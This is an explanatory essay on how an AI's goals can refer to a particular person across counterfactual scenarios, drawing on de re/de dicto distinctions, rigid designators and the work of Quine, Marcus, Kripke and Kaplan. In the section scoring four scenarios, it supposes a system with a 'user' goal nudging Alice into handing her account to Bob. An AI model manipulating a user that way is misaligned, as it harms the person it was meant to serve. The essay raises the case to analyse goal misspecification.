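# How an AI's goals can refer to particular people across counterfactual scenarios

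## What does it mean for a goal to be about a particular person?

A goal is about a particular person when success depends on how things go for that individual, even if someone else comes to match her description. "Make Alice's life go well" looks like such a goal. "Make the user's life go well" may or may not be one, even if Alice is the user. As long as things stay as they are, an AI system would act in much the same way with either goal. The goals can differ when the system compares situations that are not actual, such as the outcomes of actions it has not taken, events in a simulation, or histories in which Alice has a different life or never exists. Logicians and philosophers of language have studied reference to individuals in such situations since the middle of the twentieth century. The same questions arise in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend,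 because anyone who writes down a goal or trains it into a system must intend it to refer to someone.

### Scenarios and utility functions

A scenario, which philosophers usually call a "possible world", is a complete way things are or could have been. Christopher Menzel, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds*, starts from a woman at her desk. Her room is part of a house, the house is part of a city, and so on until one reaches everything there is, which is the actual world. History as a whole could have gone differently, and each way it could have gone is another possible world. Some of these worlds differ in who exists, since people who were born might never have been conceived.

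None of this requires believing that other possible worlds really exist. Joseph LaPorte points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* that someone who treats them as a useful fiction can reason with them in the same way.

A utility function is a rule that gives each scenario a number, higher for better. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposes that such a function U could describe his own preferences, and says he would like a powerful AI to choose the action *a* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

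E[U(w) | do(a)]

The formula gives the average utility of the scenarios *w* that might follow if the AI did *a*, weighted by their probabilities. Christiano leaves open where the probabilities come from and exactly how to read "do(a)".

Numbers may be a poor way to represent what people care about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that the habit of using simple utility functions has hidden the way people derive some of their values from other values. But a system that only ranked scenarios from worse to better, without assigning them numbers, would still need to know which person in each one is Alice.

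### Why an AI evaluates scenarios that are not actual

The most ordinary reason for an AI to consider situations that have not happened is to plan. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a model that proposes a push, generates an image of the resulting board, and plans its next push from that image. Its developers trained it on puzzles with two boxes. On puzzles with four boxes, where it saw the actual board after every fifth move, it succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 2% for a version of the same base model that chose its moves without generated images. When the developers replaced the generated images with blank ones, success fell to 1%. So the model's choices depend on the content of situations that have not happened.

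In Sokoban, any box may fill any marked square, so a planner doesn't need to track whether the box in an imagined board is the same box it started with. Identity does matter with people, and planning methods of this kind are now used outside games. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a learned model predicts the states that would follow from a candidate sequence of actions and the planner searches for the sequence with the best predicted result. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) cites systems in which a language model does the predicting, and compares them to people who simulate someone else's inner world to anticipate her reaction. An assistant that works out how Alice would take a piece of bad news is already evaluating a scenario with Alice in it.

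A detailed enough simulation might contain people, or copies of people, which makes the question of whom a goal is about more pressing. The question also arises for an updateless agent, which picks a policy by its value over all the scenarios it considered at the start, including those that later evidence rules out. Such an agent may have to assign a value to a history in which Alice never existed, even though it is talking to her.

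Finally, a goal can have a hypothetical built into its definition. In the same Arbital essay, Christiano defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. This reflection never has to happen, so the AI has to reason about a version of Christiano who exists only in the hypothetical. He says that to evaluate whole worlds we might have to "become very different people than we are today". This raises the question of whether the person who gives the verdict is still the person whose verdict the AI was supposed to follow.

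### Alice in four scenarios

Suppose an AI assistant's user is in fact Alice. Two goals seem to fit the developers' intention that it look after her. The *Alice goal* is "Alice's wellbeing". It is de re (Latin for "about the thing"), which means it concerns a particular individual, however anyone describes her. The *user goal* is "the wellbeing of whoever is the user". It is de dicto ("about what is said"), which means it concerns whoever fits the description, and that may be a different person in each scenario. The table scores both goals in four scenarios, on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 10.

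| Scenario | What happens in it | Alice goal (de re) | User goal (de dicto) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Alice is the user and has wellbeing 8. | 8 | 8 |
| w2 | Alice has wellbeing 3. Bob is the user and has wellbeing 9. | 3 | 9 |
| w3 | Alice was never born. Carol, born to the same parents, is the user and has wellbeing 10. | No obvious value | 10 |
| w4 | A simulation holds two copies of Alice, with wellbeing 7 and 2. Each takes herself to be the user. | No obvious value | No obvious value |

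Both goals give w1 a value of 8, so they can't be told apart there, but they rank w1 and w2 differently. W1 is better by the Alice goal, 8 to 3, and w2 is better by the user goal, 9 to 8. This difference can change what a system does. Suppose the system could nudge Alice into giving up her account to Bob, who is easier to please, and that the nudge would lead to w2 with probability *p* and otherwise to w1. Doing nothing leads to w1 and is worth 8 by either goal. The nudge is worth 8 − 5*p* by the Alice goal and 8 + *p* by the user goal, so for any *p* above zero it is worse than doing nothing by the Alice goal and better by the user goal. A system with the user goal would therefore choose the nudge even if its predictions and arithmetic were correct, because its developers wrote "the user" when they were thinking of Alice.

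The user goal has a value in w3 because Carol fits the description, but Alice doesn't exist there, so the Alice goal has no value unless a rule supplies one. Zero on this scale is the score of a person whose life goes as badly as possible, and it is far from clear that never existing should get the same score. The choice of rule affects any average that includes w3. For a policy that leads to w1 with probability 0.9 and w3 with probability 0.1, scoring w3 as zero gives an expected value of 7.2. Leaving w3 out and averaging over what remains gives 8, the same as a guarantee of w1. With no rule for w3, the policy has no expected value.

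The two copies in w4 cannot both be Alice in the strict sense, because two things identical to Alice would be identical to each other, and one copy is doing well while the other is not. Perhaps one of them is Alice, though nothing in the description favours either, or perhaps neither is. If both count towards the goal anyway, it could use their total score (9), their average (4.5), or the score of the worse-off copy (2), and only the total ranks w4 above w1. The user goal has a similar problem, because "the user" presupposes exactly one user. Each copy believes she is the user, but that belief may not make her the user, and perhaps nobody in w4 is using the assistant.

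### Names and descriptions

A designator is a name or description that picks out an individual. The designators "Alice" and "the user" pick out the same woman in the actual world, but they can pick out different people in other scenarios. The philosopher Saul Kripke introduced the term *rigid designator* for one that picks out the same individual in every scenario where that individual exists, and never picks out anything else. His best-known example, which LaPorte's encyclopedia entry retells, is the planet Venus. "Hesperus" is a name for Venus, and it stands for Venus whatever scenario we discuss. "The brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" also picks out Venus as things are, but if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, the description might have picked out Mars. Similarly, "the user" picks out Alice as things are, but would pick out Bob in a scenario where he was the user instead.

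A name in a goal refers to the person we use it for, even if people inside a scenario use it differently. If everyone in w2 called Bob "Alice", the Alice goal would still score 3 there, so a system could not satisfy the goal by renaming somebody.

A developer who types the name "Alice" does not necessarily get a de re goal. *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting* (2023) presents a formal logic in which a name can belong to different people in different worlds. In its example, an agent cannot tell two worlds apart. The agent can know something about a girl with a long braid, who has different names in the two worlds, or can know something about "Lia", a name that belongs to a different girl in each. The paper proves that neither kind of knowledge can be defined in terms of the other. This result concerns knowledge in one logic and does not establish anything about goals in general,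 but the example applies easily to goals. In an assistant's records, "Alice" may be only the label on an account, in which case the name will refer to whoever logs in to that account.

### The two goals in logical notation

An English sentence can often express either kind of goal. Michael Nelson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, gives an example of this ambiguity, "The shortest spy might not have been a spy." On one reading, the sentence means that it is possible that the shortest spy is not a spy, which is false, because whoever is the shortest spy in a scenario is a spy in that scenario. On the other, it means that the particular person who is in fact the shortest spy might never have become a spy, which is presumably true. The readings differ in whether the description falls inside or outside the scope of "might".

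Goals have the same structure. G means "the AI has the goal that", and OnlyUser(x) means that x is the user and nobody else is. The symbol ∃x means "there is someone, x, such that", and ∧ means "and".

De dicto: G ∃x (OnlyUser(x) ∧ x flourishes)

De re: ∃x (OnlyUser(x) ∧ G (x flourishes))

In the de dicto formula, the description is inside the goal, so it refers to whoever is the user in each scenario: Alice in w1, Bob in w2 and Carol in w3. In the de re formula, the description is outside the goal. It picks out Alice as the user in the actual world, and the variable x inside the goal then refers to her, so the AI's goal is about Alice whether or not she is the user in a given scenario. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that such a formula, in which a variable inside an attitude is bound from outside it, made no sense. His objection needs an answer before anyone can rely on the de re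 formula.

The same contrast holds for utility functions. Let @ stand for the actual world and user(w) for the person who is the user in world w.

User goal: D(w) = the wellbeing in w of user(w)

Alice goal: R(w) = the wellbeing in w of user(@)

D and R differ only in the argument of "user", which is the scenario being evaluated in D and always the actual world, @, in R. Since user(@) is Alice, R gives the same scores as a goal that names her, provided the name is rigid, meaning that it refers to the same person in every scenario.

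Scope also matters in proposals that weren't written to address this problem. Christiano, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", and he means this de dicto. If the AI buys apples because it thinks H likes apples, but H prefers oranges, the AI still counts as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants and was wrong about what that is. Christiano applies the de dicto reading to *what H wants*. His definition is compatible with *H* meaning either Alice or whoever operates the system.

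Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company intends for its AI model Claude, uses "user" for a role. Even another instance of Claude can fill it, when one instance sends instructions to others. A role seems the right thing to refer to when deciding whose instructions to follow, since an assistant should take requests from the person in front of it. But the document also tells Claude to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing, which goes on after the conversation ends, when the person is no longer anyone's user. The natural reading is that the role picks someone out now and the concern then stays with that person, which is the de re pattern applied to time. Ordinary readers make this switch from role to person without noticing it, but a formula would have to state it.

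### What a full specification must settle

Someone who wants an AI to have a goal about Alice has three things to settle.

1. **Who is meant.** The specification needs a designator that picks out Alice in the actual world, and it must fix whether that designator applies once, there, or afresh in every scenario.
2. **Who counts as that person in another scenario.** The Alice in w2 has a different life from the Alice in w1, and the table simply stipulated that she is the same woman. Menzel notes that de re claims, as the standard theory interprets them, depend on one individual's existing in many possible worlds. The user goal avoids this, because it needs only to find who fits the description in each scenario, but it does so by giving up on Alice.
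3. **What to do when there is nobody, or more than one.** The Alice goal needs a rule for w3, and both goals need one for w4. The rule could assign a value, leave the scenario out of the comparison, or combine the scores of several candidates, and as the sums above show, these can lead to different choices even when everyone agrees about the facts.

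## Can a statement about what is possible or desired be about a particular individual?

In the de re formula for a goal about the user, ∃x (OnlyUser(x) ∧ G (x flourishes)), a quantifier outside the goal operator G binds a variable inside it. Philosophers call this "quantifying in", and Quine objected to it from the 1940s onwards, whether the operator was "necessarily", "believes" or "wants". His argument about necessity differs from his argument about belief and desire, so a good answer to one may not answer the other.

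### The number of the planets

Quine (1953), in *From a Logical Point of View*, begins with a test for whether a name in a sentence simply stands for a thing. If it does, replacing it with another name for the same thing can't make a true sentence false. The painter Giorgione, whose nickname means "big George", had the surname Barbarelli. "Giorgione was so called because of his size" is true, but "Barbarelli was so called because of his size" is false, so the name in that sentence does more than stand for the man. Quine calls a context that fails this test "referentially opaque".

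He argues that "necessarily" creates such a context. Here the word means "true by logic and meaning alone", and the count of planets is the one astronomers accepted at the time:

1. 9 is necessarily greater than 7.
2. The number of the planets is 9.
3. Therefore, the number of the planets is necessarily greater than 7.

The premises seem true, but the conclusion seems false, since the solar system might have had only five planets.

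Quantifying in creates a further problem. It is natural to infer from the first premise that something is necessarily greater than 7, or ∃x □(x > 7), where □ means "necessarily". Quine asks which number this is. It should be 9, but 9 is the number of the planets, and we have just denied that the number of the planets is necessarily greater than 7. He concludes that being necessarily greater than 7 is not a trait of a number, but depends on how someone refers to it.

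To show that the problem does not come from the phrase "the number of the planets", Quine gives a version without any names or phrases of that kind. Only 9 satisfies the condition x = √x + √x + √x ≠ √x, and it follows from this condition by arithmetic that x > 7. The condition "there are exactly x planets" also singles out 9, but it does not follow from that condition that x > 7. Quine accepts that the first condition necessarily implies "x > 7", but he sees no sense in asking whether the number itself, apart from any condition, is necessarily greater than 7. He does not object to □ ∃x (x > 7), where the quantifier is inside the necessity operator. In a game that cannot end in a tie, it is necessary that some player will win, but there is no particular player who necessarily wins.

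The objection also applies to ordinary counterfactuals. Calling a lump of sugar soluble means that it would dissolve if it were in water, so, as Quine points out, general statements about soluble things place a variable inside a claim about what would happen. He did not know whether any sense of "necessarily" made this legitimate. "There is someone who would be worse off if the AI did this" has the same form, so a planner that compares outcomes for a particular person relies on the kind of claim Quine found doubtful.

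The logicians Alonzo Church and Rudolf Carnap tried to rescue these formulas by letting the variables stand only for concepts, so that the concept of 9 and the concept of the number of the planets count as two things. Quine replied that the same problem arises for concepts. Any condition that singles out one thing, even a concept, still singles it out when we add an unrelated truth, such as that Boston is in Massachusetts. But logic and meaning alone do not make the original condition and the longer one equivalent. The repair also would not help with a goal about Alice's wellbeing, because the variable would stand for the concept of Alice, which has no wellbeing.

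Quine thought one could keep the formulas only by holding that a thing has some of its traits necessarily and others contingently, whatever we call it, and that some ways of specifying 9 reveal its nature better than others. He called this view Aristotelian essentialism, considered it unreasonable, and concluded "so much the worse for quantified modal logic".

### Wanting a sloop

Desires raise a similar problem that doesn't involve essences. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), Quine points out that "I want a sloop" can mean two things. The speaker may want a particular sloop, or may want what Quine calls "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop would do.

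Relational: ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have x)

Notional: I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I have x)

Quine uses "relational" and "notional" for roughly what others call de re and de dicto. In another of his examples, Witold wishes for a president. This could mean that he has a particular candidate in mind, or just that he wants his country to have a presidential form of government. The difference between the two readings is especially large for belief. Nearly everyone believes that there are spies, but few people believe of any particular person that they are a spy.

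The relational formulas quantify into propositional attitudes, and Quine uses a story to show the problem with this. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and believes that he is a spy. Ralph also knows vaguely of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing once at the beach and believes is not a spy. Both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt, but Ralph doesn't realise this. Does Ralph believe Ortcutt to be a spy? If we say yes because Ralph believes it of the man in the brown hat, we have to say so even though Ralph sincerely tells people, "Bernard J. Ortcutt is no spy." If we say that Ralph believes it of the man in the brown hat but not of the man at the beach, we are no longer describing a relation between Ralph and a man, since they are the same man.

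Quine does not give up on relational belief, however. He proposes to treat it as a relation among three things: Ralph, Ortcutt, and the attribute of being a spy. Ralph believes this attribute *of* Ortcutt. Ortcutt's name now stands outside the part of the sentence that describes how Ralph thinks, so any other name for him will do as well, and so will a variable. He extends the treatment to wishing and striving. On this pattern the de re goal becomes

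∃x (OnlyUser(x) ∧ the AI wants flourishing of x)

which Quine would accept as meaningful. His objection to the original formula is therefore less drastic for goals than it first appears, because he supplies a replacement himself.

The replacement allows Ralph to believe of Ortcutt that he is a spy and also believe of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine accepts both, but denies that together they amount to the belief that Ortcutt both is and isn't a spy. Goals can conflict in the same way. Suppose a bank's AI system wants to give the holder of account 12 access to her money, and wants to keep out a caller who has twice failed the security questions. Both are Alice. The system then wants of Alice that she get in and wants of her that she stay out. It has made no logical error, but it will keep working against its own goals until it learns that the account holder and the caller are the same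 person.

### Scope and tags

Arthur Smullyan, in *Modality and description* (1948), took up the planets argument and blamed the way it treats descriptions. Following Bertrand Russell, he read a phrase such as "the number of the planets" as shorthand for the claim that exactly one thing fits a description. If Planets(x) means that x, and nothing else, is how many planets there are, the conclusion has two readings:

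Narrow scope: □ ∃x (Planets(x) ∧ x > 7)

Wide scope: ∃x (Planets(x) ∧ □(x > 7))

Neither reading of the conclusion gives a valid argument from true premises to a false conclusion. If "the number of planets" has narrow scope, the conclusion is false but doesn't follow from the premises. If it has wide scope, the conclusion follows and is true, because the number of planets is 9, and 9 could not have been smaller than 7.

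This is a good answer to the argument in its numbered form. But as Quine replied, the wide-scope formula quantifies in, so Smullyan may use it only if such formulas already make sense, and the version with square roots contains no description whose scope he could adjust. Quine also noticed that Russell's original theory let scope affect truth only when nothing fitted the description, whereas Smullyan needs scope to matter even when something does. Separating the Alice goal from the user goal also requires scope to matter in that case, since the two goals differ even though Alice really is the user.

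Ruth Barcan Marcus, one of the founders of quantified modal logic, gave the lecture *Modalities and Intensional Languages* in 1962, with Quine as her commentator. She asks us to imagine an inventory of everything that some culture counts as a thing, with a randomly chosen whole number assigned to each. The number doesn't describe the thing it is assigned to. She says a proper name works the same way, in that it has no meaning and "simply tags". If *a* and *b* are two tags for one thing, then "*a* is *b*" reports the same fact as "*a* is *a*", so it is necessary, and either tag can replace the other after "necessarily". "9 is the number of the planets" is a looser kind of equivalence that might have failed to hold, so "9" and "the number of the planets" can't replace each other there.

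Marcus also has a test for whether a phrase has become a name. If some astronomical cataclysm meant that Venus was no longer the first star of the evening, and people still called it "the evening star", the phrase would have become a name. Developers could apply the same test to "the user" by imagining that Bob took over Alice's account. They had been using the phrase as a name if they would still call Alice "the user", and as a description if they would call Bob that instead.

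Marcus's lecture ends with a small formal model that comes close to meeting Quine's demand for a sense in which a necessity can hold of the thing itself. In the model, every scenario draws on one fixed stock of individuals. To check whether ∃x □(x > 7) is true, we pick an individual from the stock, let x stand for it, and see whether that individual exceeds 7 in every scenario. The check uses no description of the individual. The drawback is that no scenario can include anyone outside the original stock, which makes it awkward to represent Carol, the daughter Alice's parents had in place of Alice in scenario w3.

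Marcus denied that her logic was committed to essentialism in any troubling form. Quine had written elsewhere that mathematicians are supposedly necessarily rational but only accidentally two-legged, while cyclists are necessarily two-legged but only accidentally rational. He asked what we should say about someone who is both a mathematician and a cyclist. Marcus answered that the necessary truth is the conditional "if she is a mathematician, she is rational". Together with the fact that the woman is a mathematician, this implies that she is rational, but not that she is necessarily rational. The traits that are necessary on Marcus's logic are ones such as being identical to oneself, which a person can accept without believing in hidden natures.

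### Rigid designators and the necessity of identity

Quine had pointed out that anyone who accepts quantified modal logic will have to accept that identity is never a matter of chance. Marcus had already proved this in a paper of 1947. The short proof takes three lines, with ∀x for "for every x" and → for "if ... then":

1. ∀x □(x = x)
2. ∀x ∀y (x = y → (□(x = x) → □(x = y)))
3. ∀x ∀y (x = y → □(x = y))

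Line 1 means that everything is necessarily identical to itself. Line 2 applies the principle that if x and y are one thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. By line 1, x is necessarily identical to x, so if x and y are one thing, y is necessarily identical to x too. Line 3 follows. Because the proof places variables after □, it can't persuade someone who rejects quantifying in. But anyone who accepts quantifying in is also committed to line 3.

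Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals and was the first Postmaster General of the United States, but the inventor of bifocals might not have been the first Postmaster General. This seems to be a counterexample to the necessity of identity. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) gives Kripke's reply, which is that one person did both only contingently, but Franklin could never have been someone other than Franklin. The proof concerns individuals, and it carries over to a sentence with two names only if both names are rigid. Marcus and Kripke both deserve credit for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rigid Designators*, philosophers argued in the 1990s over how much of Kripke's theory came from Marcus, whose formal work had removed doubts about the necessity of identity.

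The result limits which things a value specification may treat as identical. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke applies it to René Descartes, who held that his mind could exist without his body. Without saying whether Descartes was right, Kripke argues that anyone who accepts this view must deny that Descartes *was* his body, because if they were identical, neither could exist without the other. Likewise, a developer who writes that Alice *is* a certain body has ruled out every scenario in which she exists without it. If the developer only meant that the body is a convenient way to find her, the specification should use a weaker relation than "is".

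A Quinean can still object that even a name doesn't pick out an individual independently of any description. Antti Keskinen's *Quine on objects and de re modality* defends Quine by arguing that a theory only ever gives us an object under some description, an "object-qua-F", so how we specify a thing always interferes with judgments about what is possible for it. If so, using a label like "Alice" involves an unstated choice about which of her features to hold fixed across scenarios.

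Quine complained that de re necessity requires an "invidious attitude" towards some ways of specifying a thing. Perhaps it does, but that is a more serious objection to a claim about metaphysics than to a goal. Someone who sets a goal can favour whichever specification they like. They can decide that the goal should follow Alice, whoever holds the account, and they need no theory of essences to justify this. In *Quantifying In* (1968), the philosopher David Kaplan had no intuition that people have essential properties, but thought that quantified modal logic might still be interesting if people identified individuals across scenarios from the standpoint of "a frankly special interest". Looking after Alice is an interest of that sort.

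Rigid names do not solve the problem about attitudes, though. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both rigid and both name Venus, yet people once believed things about Hesperus that they would have denied about Phosphorus. Marcus conceded the point, using Quine as an example. When he reviewed her paper on identity, he knew that a certain formula was equivalent to itself but didn't know that it was equivalent to another, although she had proved that it was. The same problem arises for an AI's goals. Giving account 12 and the suspicious caller a rigid name each would not help the bank's system recognize that both names refer to Alice.

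### Exportation and the shortest spy

Quine's three-place relation lets us say that Ralph believes something of Ortcutt, but we also need to know when this is true. In the 1956 paper, Quine relies on a step he calls exportation, which takes us from "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" to "Ralph believes of the man in the brown hat that he is a spy". The description is now outside the belief, so any other designator for the same man can replace it.

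Kaplan showed how to justify the step. Suppose that "Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy" simply means that there is some name or description α which denotes Ortcutt and which Ralph would put in the blank of "___ is a spy":

∃α [α denotes Ortcutt ∧ Ralph believes ⌜α is a spy⌝]

The corner marks stand for the sentence formed by putting α in its place. Since "the man in the brown hat" denotes the man in the brown hat, exportation always works on this definition, and Quine's new relation needs only ordinary belief and the relation between a phrase and what it denotes.

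Kaplan then found that the definition makes it too easy to have a belief about a particular person. Ralph, like most people, believes that there are spies. He also believes that no two of them are exactly the same height, so he believes that the shortest spy is a spy. Suppose that there is in fact one shortest spy. Exportation then lets us infer that Ralph believes of that person that he or she is a spy. This should interest the FBI, yet Ralph has reasoned only from general beliefs about spies and their heights. The inference therefore removes the vast difference that Quine saw between believing that there are spies and suspecting someone in particular. The same problem arises without using height. Kaplan observes that no two people are born at exactly the same time and place, so one could order all spies by birth and make the same argument about the first. Quine later gave up unrestricted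 exportation.

The same problem arises with necessity. The number of the planets is necessarily the number of the planets, so if we may move any description outside the scope of "necessarily", 9 is necessarily the number of the planets. By the same reasoning, the user is necessarily the user, so Alice is necessarily the user, and scenario w2, in which Bob replaces her, is impossible. For numbers, Kaplan allowed only "standard names" to move outside, such as numerals, whose reference depends only on the rules of language. He thought that people cannot have standard names, in part because any of us might not have existed.

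For belief he proposed something else, starting from photographs. A photograph is *of* the person who stood before the camera, even if it looks more like somebody else. Kaplan reports that one recent picture of himself resembled the television host Steve Allen. A police artist's drawing, based on what witnesses say, is of the criminal however badly it turns out, while a drawing of Santa Claus based on a poem is of nobody, even if it looks exactly like some man. Kaplan thinks that names and descriptions in someone's mind have this kind of history too. Their content determines whom they denote, but the chain of causes through which the person acquired them determines whom they are of. He then requires three things before a name α represents a person x to Ralph:

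1. α denotes x.
2. α is a name *of* x for Ralph, meaning that x played the right part in how Ralph came to have it.
3. α is vivid enough, meaning that it belongs to a detailed conception of the kind we have of people we know.

Exportation is legitimate only for names that meet all the conditions. "The shortest spy" fails the second condition, because the shortest spy had no part in Ralph's thinking. So does "Newman 1", a name that Kaplan imagines giving to the first child born in the twenty-second century. He does not accept that formally naming the child could give him beliefs about it. The third condition rules out cases like that of Sherlock Holmes when he has just seen a body. His idea of "the murderer" comes from the murderer, by way of the corpse, but there won't be anyone whom Holmes believes to be the murderer until he has enough evidence.

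The account can handle some of the messy cases that arise in any system with records about people. Kaplan describes a liar who introduces a man called Wyman to Ralph as "Ortcutt". Ralph's "Ortcutt" is then partly a name of Wyman and partly of Ortcutt, like a trick photograph with one man's head on another's body. Kaplan suggests removing whatever is inaccurate or comes from the wrong person, then checking whether the rest still denotes someone and is still vivid. An assistant that has merged two customers' files could use the same procedure.

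Vivid names do not prevent cases like Ortcutt's, however. Ralph can have two rich conceptions of one man and never connect them. Kaplan points out that denials then become ambiguous, and the ambiguity has consequences for anyone who wants assurances about an AI. "The bank's system does not want Alice locked out" could mean either of these, where "represents" abbreviates the three conditions:

Weak: ∃α [α represents Alice to the system ∧ ¬(the system wants ⌜α is locked out⌝)]

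Strong: ¬∃α [α represents Alice to the system ∧ the system wants ⌜α is locked out⌝]

The weak claim is true, because the system has no wish to lock out the holder of account 12. If it also has a vivid enough conception of the suspicious caller, the strong claim is false, and only the strong claim would reassure Alice. Kaplan thought that Quine's notation could not express both claims. Sean Crawford defends Quine in *Quantifiers and propositional attitudes* (2008). He argues that the criticism overlooks Quine's assumptions about how thought and language are connected, and that the supposed trouble over exportation comes from the critics' own conflation. Even if Crawford is right about Quine, anyone who checks an AI's goals still has to say which of the two claims they checked.

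### The case for unrestricted exportation

Some philosophers, known as latitudinarians, accept the conclusion that Kaplan thought absurd. They say that Ralph does believe of the shortest spy that he is a spy, and that Kaplan's first definition was correct as it stood. This view is more plausible than it sounds.

Latitudinarianism explains de re attitudes using only what any account needs anyway. Kaplan's alternative depends on vividness, which comes in degrees and, as he admits, varies with people's interests. It would be odd if whether Ralph has a belief about a man depended on how much detail we happened to care about. Latitudinarians can also explain why the FBI stays away. They can say that "There is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy" is true but useless to the FBI, and that it is misleading because people usually say such things only when they have a suspect in mind.

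Everyday speech also gives some support to the view that someone can have a desire about a particular person they know only by description. A lottery company spends a week looking for the holder of the winning ticket without knowing who it is. When Alice comes in with the ticket, a clerk says, "We've been trying to reach you all week." The remark is ordinary, and if it is also true, the company was trying to reach Alice when it had only a description of her.

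But suppose the company rechecks the draw and finds that Bob held the winning ticket. It will now try to reach Bob instead of Alice, because its aim concerned her only while she seemed to fit the description. The user goal works the same way. Alice is the user, so by unrestricted exportation a system with that goal wants of Alice that she flourish, yet it will still nudge her into giving up her account to Bob. A latitudinarian can fairly reply that "wants of Alice" is only meant to report how the system's present goal is related to the actual Alice, not what the goal favours in other scenarios. That reply defends the view as an account of how we talk about attitudes, but it also means that a developer can't use "wants of Alice", in this sense, to specify a goal that stays about Alice even if someone else becomes the user.

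### What a goal about Alice requires

By latitudinarian standards, an AI has a goal about Alice if its goal contains a description that fits her. Every assistant with the user goal meets this standard, including one that would replace her with Bob.

The accounts of Marcus and Kripke suggest that requiring the designator in the goal to be rigid rules this out. A designator can be rigid even if whoever introduces it isn't acquainted with the person. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, LaPorte gives the example of someone who introduces the name "Joy" for the most joy-filled individual there is, without any idea who that might be. The name is still rigid, and it stands for that same individual even in scenarios where he or she is glum. Similarly, user(@), "the person who is the user in the actual world", is rigid, and a developer could write it into a system before launch, when nobody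 has signed up.

A name can be causally connected to something in the world without being rigid. LaPorte's other invented name is "Originalowner", which someone introduces while pointing at an old painting. In each scenario, it refers to whoever first owned the painting there, so it refers to different people in different scenarios despite its causal connection to the painting. "The owner of this laptop" would do the same in a goal, even if the laptop were on Alice's desk.

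Kaplan would say that a system whose only designator for Alice is user(@), and which has never dealt with her, wants nothing for *her*, just as he has no beliefs about Newman 1. For a desire to be about Alice, he requires the system to have a name that denotes her, that she helped to bring about, and that belongs to a detailed conception of her. The name need not be rigid, so an assistant could know Alice extremely well as "the user" and still stop wanting anything for her once Bob became the user.

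It seems best to treat the two requirements as answers to separate questions. A utility function only has to return a number for each scenario, and a rigid designator is enough for that, as long as there is a fact about which person in the scenario is Alice. Whether an AI can be said to care about Alice, and whether it can do anything for her, depends on its connection to her. For example, a system might have the goal user(@) before launch and think Alice and Bob equally likely to be its actual user. In scenario w2, Alice's wellbeing is 3 and Bob's is 9, so w2 is worth 3 if the actual user is Alice and 9 if it is Bob. The system knows every score in w2, but it can only assign w2 an expected value of 6. Once Alice has signed up and the system has got to know her, it can assign w2 a value of 3. Its goal is the same as before, but through the connection it has learned whom the goal is about.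 The connection only has to hold in the actual world for this purpose, though how to treat scenarios in which Alice and the system never meet is a further question.

Neither requirement determines which person in w2 is Alice. Kaplan said that a name that picked out a person as reliably as a numeral picks out a number would presuppose an answer to "the more puzzling problem" of what makes someone in one possible world the same person as someone in another. Kripke answered that there is usually nothing to find out, because we stipulate whom a scenario is about when we describe it.

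## What makes someone in another scenario the same person?

In scenario w2, Bob is the user and Alice has a wellbeing of 3. The woman with a wellbeing of 3 is Alice, and not somebody like her, because we described w2 as a scenario about Alice. Kripke makes the same point about Richard Nixon, who won the American presidential election of 1968 and might have lost it. We can already refer to Nixon, so we can ask what would have happened to him if he had lost. Kripke argues that we don't need a list of qualities to recognise Nixon by, because possible worlds are "stipulated, not discovered by powerful telescopes". He thinks people who want such a list mistakenly imagine a possible world as a foreign country that they observe from outside, where they can see that a man has red hair but not that he is Nixon.

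Plantinga (2003), in *Essays in the Metaphysics of Modality*, takes the same view about Socrates. If someone asks which person in the scenario is Socrates, the answer is just "Socrates", and there is nothing more to find out. Plantinga compares this with identity over time. The baby Socrates looked nothing like the bearded old man, but nobody needs to find a visible mark that he had all his life before agreeing that he was once a baby.

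The comparison with time also helps with a logical worry. Identical things share all their properties, so how can one woman have a wellbeing of 8 in w1 and 3 in w2? Chisholm (1967), in *Identity through Possible Worlds*, considers an answer based on the biblical Adam, who was young when he ate the forbidden fruit and old at 930. Being young at one time is compatible with being old at another, just as faring well in one scenario is compatible with faring badly in another. Chisholm was not sure this was enough, because we know independently that the young Adam and the old Adam are one man, and he did not see how we know this about men in different possible worlds.

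### How to tell, and what makes it so

A criterion of identity can be a way of telling whether two things are the same, or it can be whatever makes them the same. Alice's fingerprints are a good way of telling whether the woman at the door is Alice, but she could lose them in a fire and still be Alice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transworld Identity* discusses three reasons for demanding a criterion: that without one we could not recognise a person in another possible world, could not be sure whom we were talking about, or could not understand the claim that she exists there. Stipulating that a scenario is about Alice deals with all three. We don't inspect other possible worlds, so we don't need to recognise her in them. We know whom we are talking about because we specified that it was Alice. And anyone who understands "Alice might have been a carpenter" already understands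 what it means for there to be a scenario in which she is one.

Something might still make the carpenter Alice, even if we don't need to know what it is. Lenart (2026), in *Modal Essentialism, Possible Worlds and the Problem of De Re Representation*, calls the problem of identifying people in other possible worlds a pseudo-problem, but thinks the question of what makes them the same people is genuine. One sign of this is that stipulations can fail. Koslicki, in *Essence and Identity*, argues that "Nixon might have been a poached egg" doesn't describe a scenario about Nixon, because no poached egg could be him. If she is right, there are limits to what we can stipulate about a person, and something about the person must explain those limits.

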